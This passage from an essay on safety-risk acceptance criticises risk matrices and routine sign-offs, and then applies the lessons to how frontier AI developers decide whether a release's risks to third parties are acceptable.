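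Cox also found that typical matrices can reliably compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When severe accidents are rarer than minor ones, as is common, using a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

The top category, "catastrophic", is especially broad. It includes both one death and a million, so the American matrix is nearly useless for comparing the dangers that AI developers worry about most. A cell also does not show how uncertain an estimate is, since a rating of "remote" can be based on thirty years of records or on an engineer's guess.

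A programme can also lower a risk rating by splitting one hazard into several. If ten faults each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a critical accident, each one rated separately is a medium risk, which the programme manager may accept. Together they have about a 1 in 200 chance of causing such an accident. That is a serious risk, and the decision to accept it belongs to someone more senior.

These criticisms rule out using a matrix to divide a safety budget, because that requires comparing risks accurately. Deciding who should sign for a risk requires less accuracy. If a borderline risk is sent one level too high, a senior official spends an hour on it unnecessarily. Organisations can prevent most risks from being sent too low by adding up the faults that lead to the same accident, recording a range for each probability, and using the higher level when the range crosses a boundary. They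 also need severity categories that extend well beyond a single death.

### When signing becomes routine

An official who has to sign many risk acceptances every month may do so without much thought. The Nimrod safety case had all the required signatures. Using a more senior signatory can make this worse, since senior people have less time to read and rely more on summaries written by those who want approval.

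Sending only the larger risks upwards helps by limiting the number of requests each senior acceptor must review. An organisation can also check whether its acceptors ever refuse. Suppose a careful acceptor would reject or send back one request in 20. The chance of approving 60 in a row would then be less than 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the organisation should look into a run that long. The run may have an innocent explanation, such as staff fixing problems before they ask for a signature. To check, the organisation could pick a few records and ask the acceptor to recall, without notes, the main unresolved doubt in each.

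Even a careless signature identifies who was responsible, but that mostly helps after an accident. To prevent one, the acceptor needs enough time to read the evidence and a realistic option to refuse. The depot's director has that option because the drivers can always operate the pump.

### Accepting risk on other people's behalf

The depot's director signs to accept a risk that falls mostly on the families across the road, who do not share in the profits and have not been asked for permission. The American rule on users' representatives partly addresses this problem for soldiers, because their own command must agree to the larger risks. But it does not require agreement from anyone representing civilians who live beside a test range.

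Requiring everyone's consent would not work, because a single household could then close the depot or block a road or an airport. Democracies usually have a public authority set and enforce limits instead. The residents did not agree to the tank, but they can vote for the government that oversees the regulator, and the regulator can shut the depot. The ALARP test also protects them by requiring the owner to spend more on their safety than an ordinary cost-benefit test would.

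Frontier AI lacks most of this protection. Under the EU's code of practice, developers choose their own risk tiers and decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. Many of the people exposed have never used the product and live in countries with no say over the company. Developers can fairly reply that the benefits are also spread widely, and that people lose something when a release is delayed. Even so, a company that earns money from a release is badly placed to weigh those benefits against the risks to strangers.

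Anthropic largely concedes this. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Until that exists, a company could give outsiders something like the role of the American users' representative. Anthropic could require the trust's agreement whenever the assessed risk reaches a stated level, however the company justifies going ahead. The trust does not represent the public, so its agreement would not amount to consent, but a body with less to gain from the release could refuse it.
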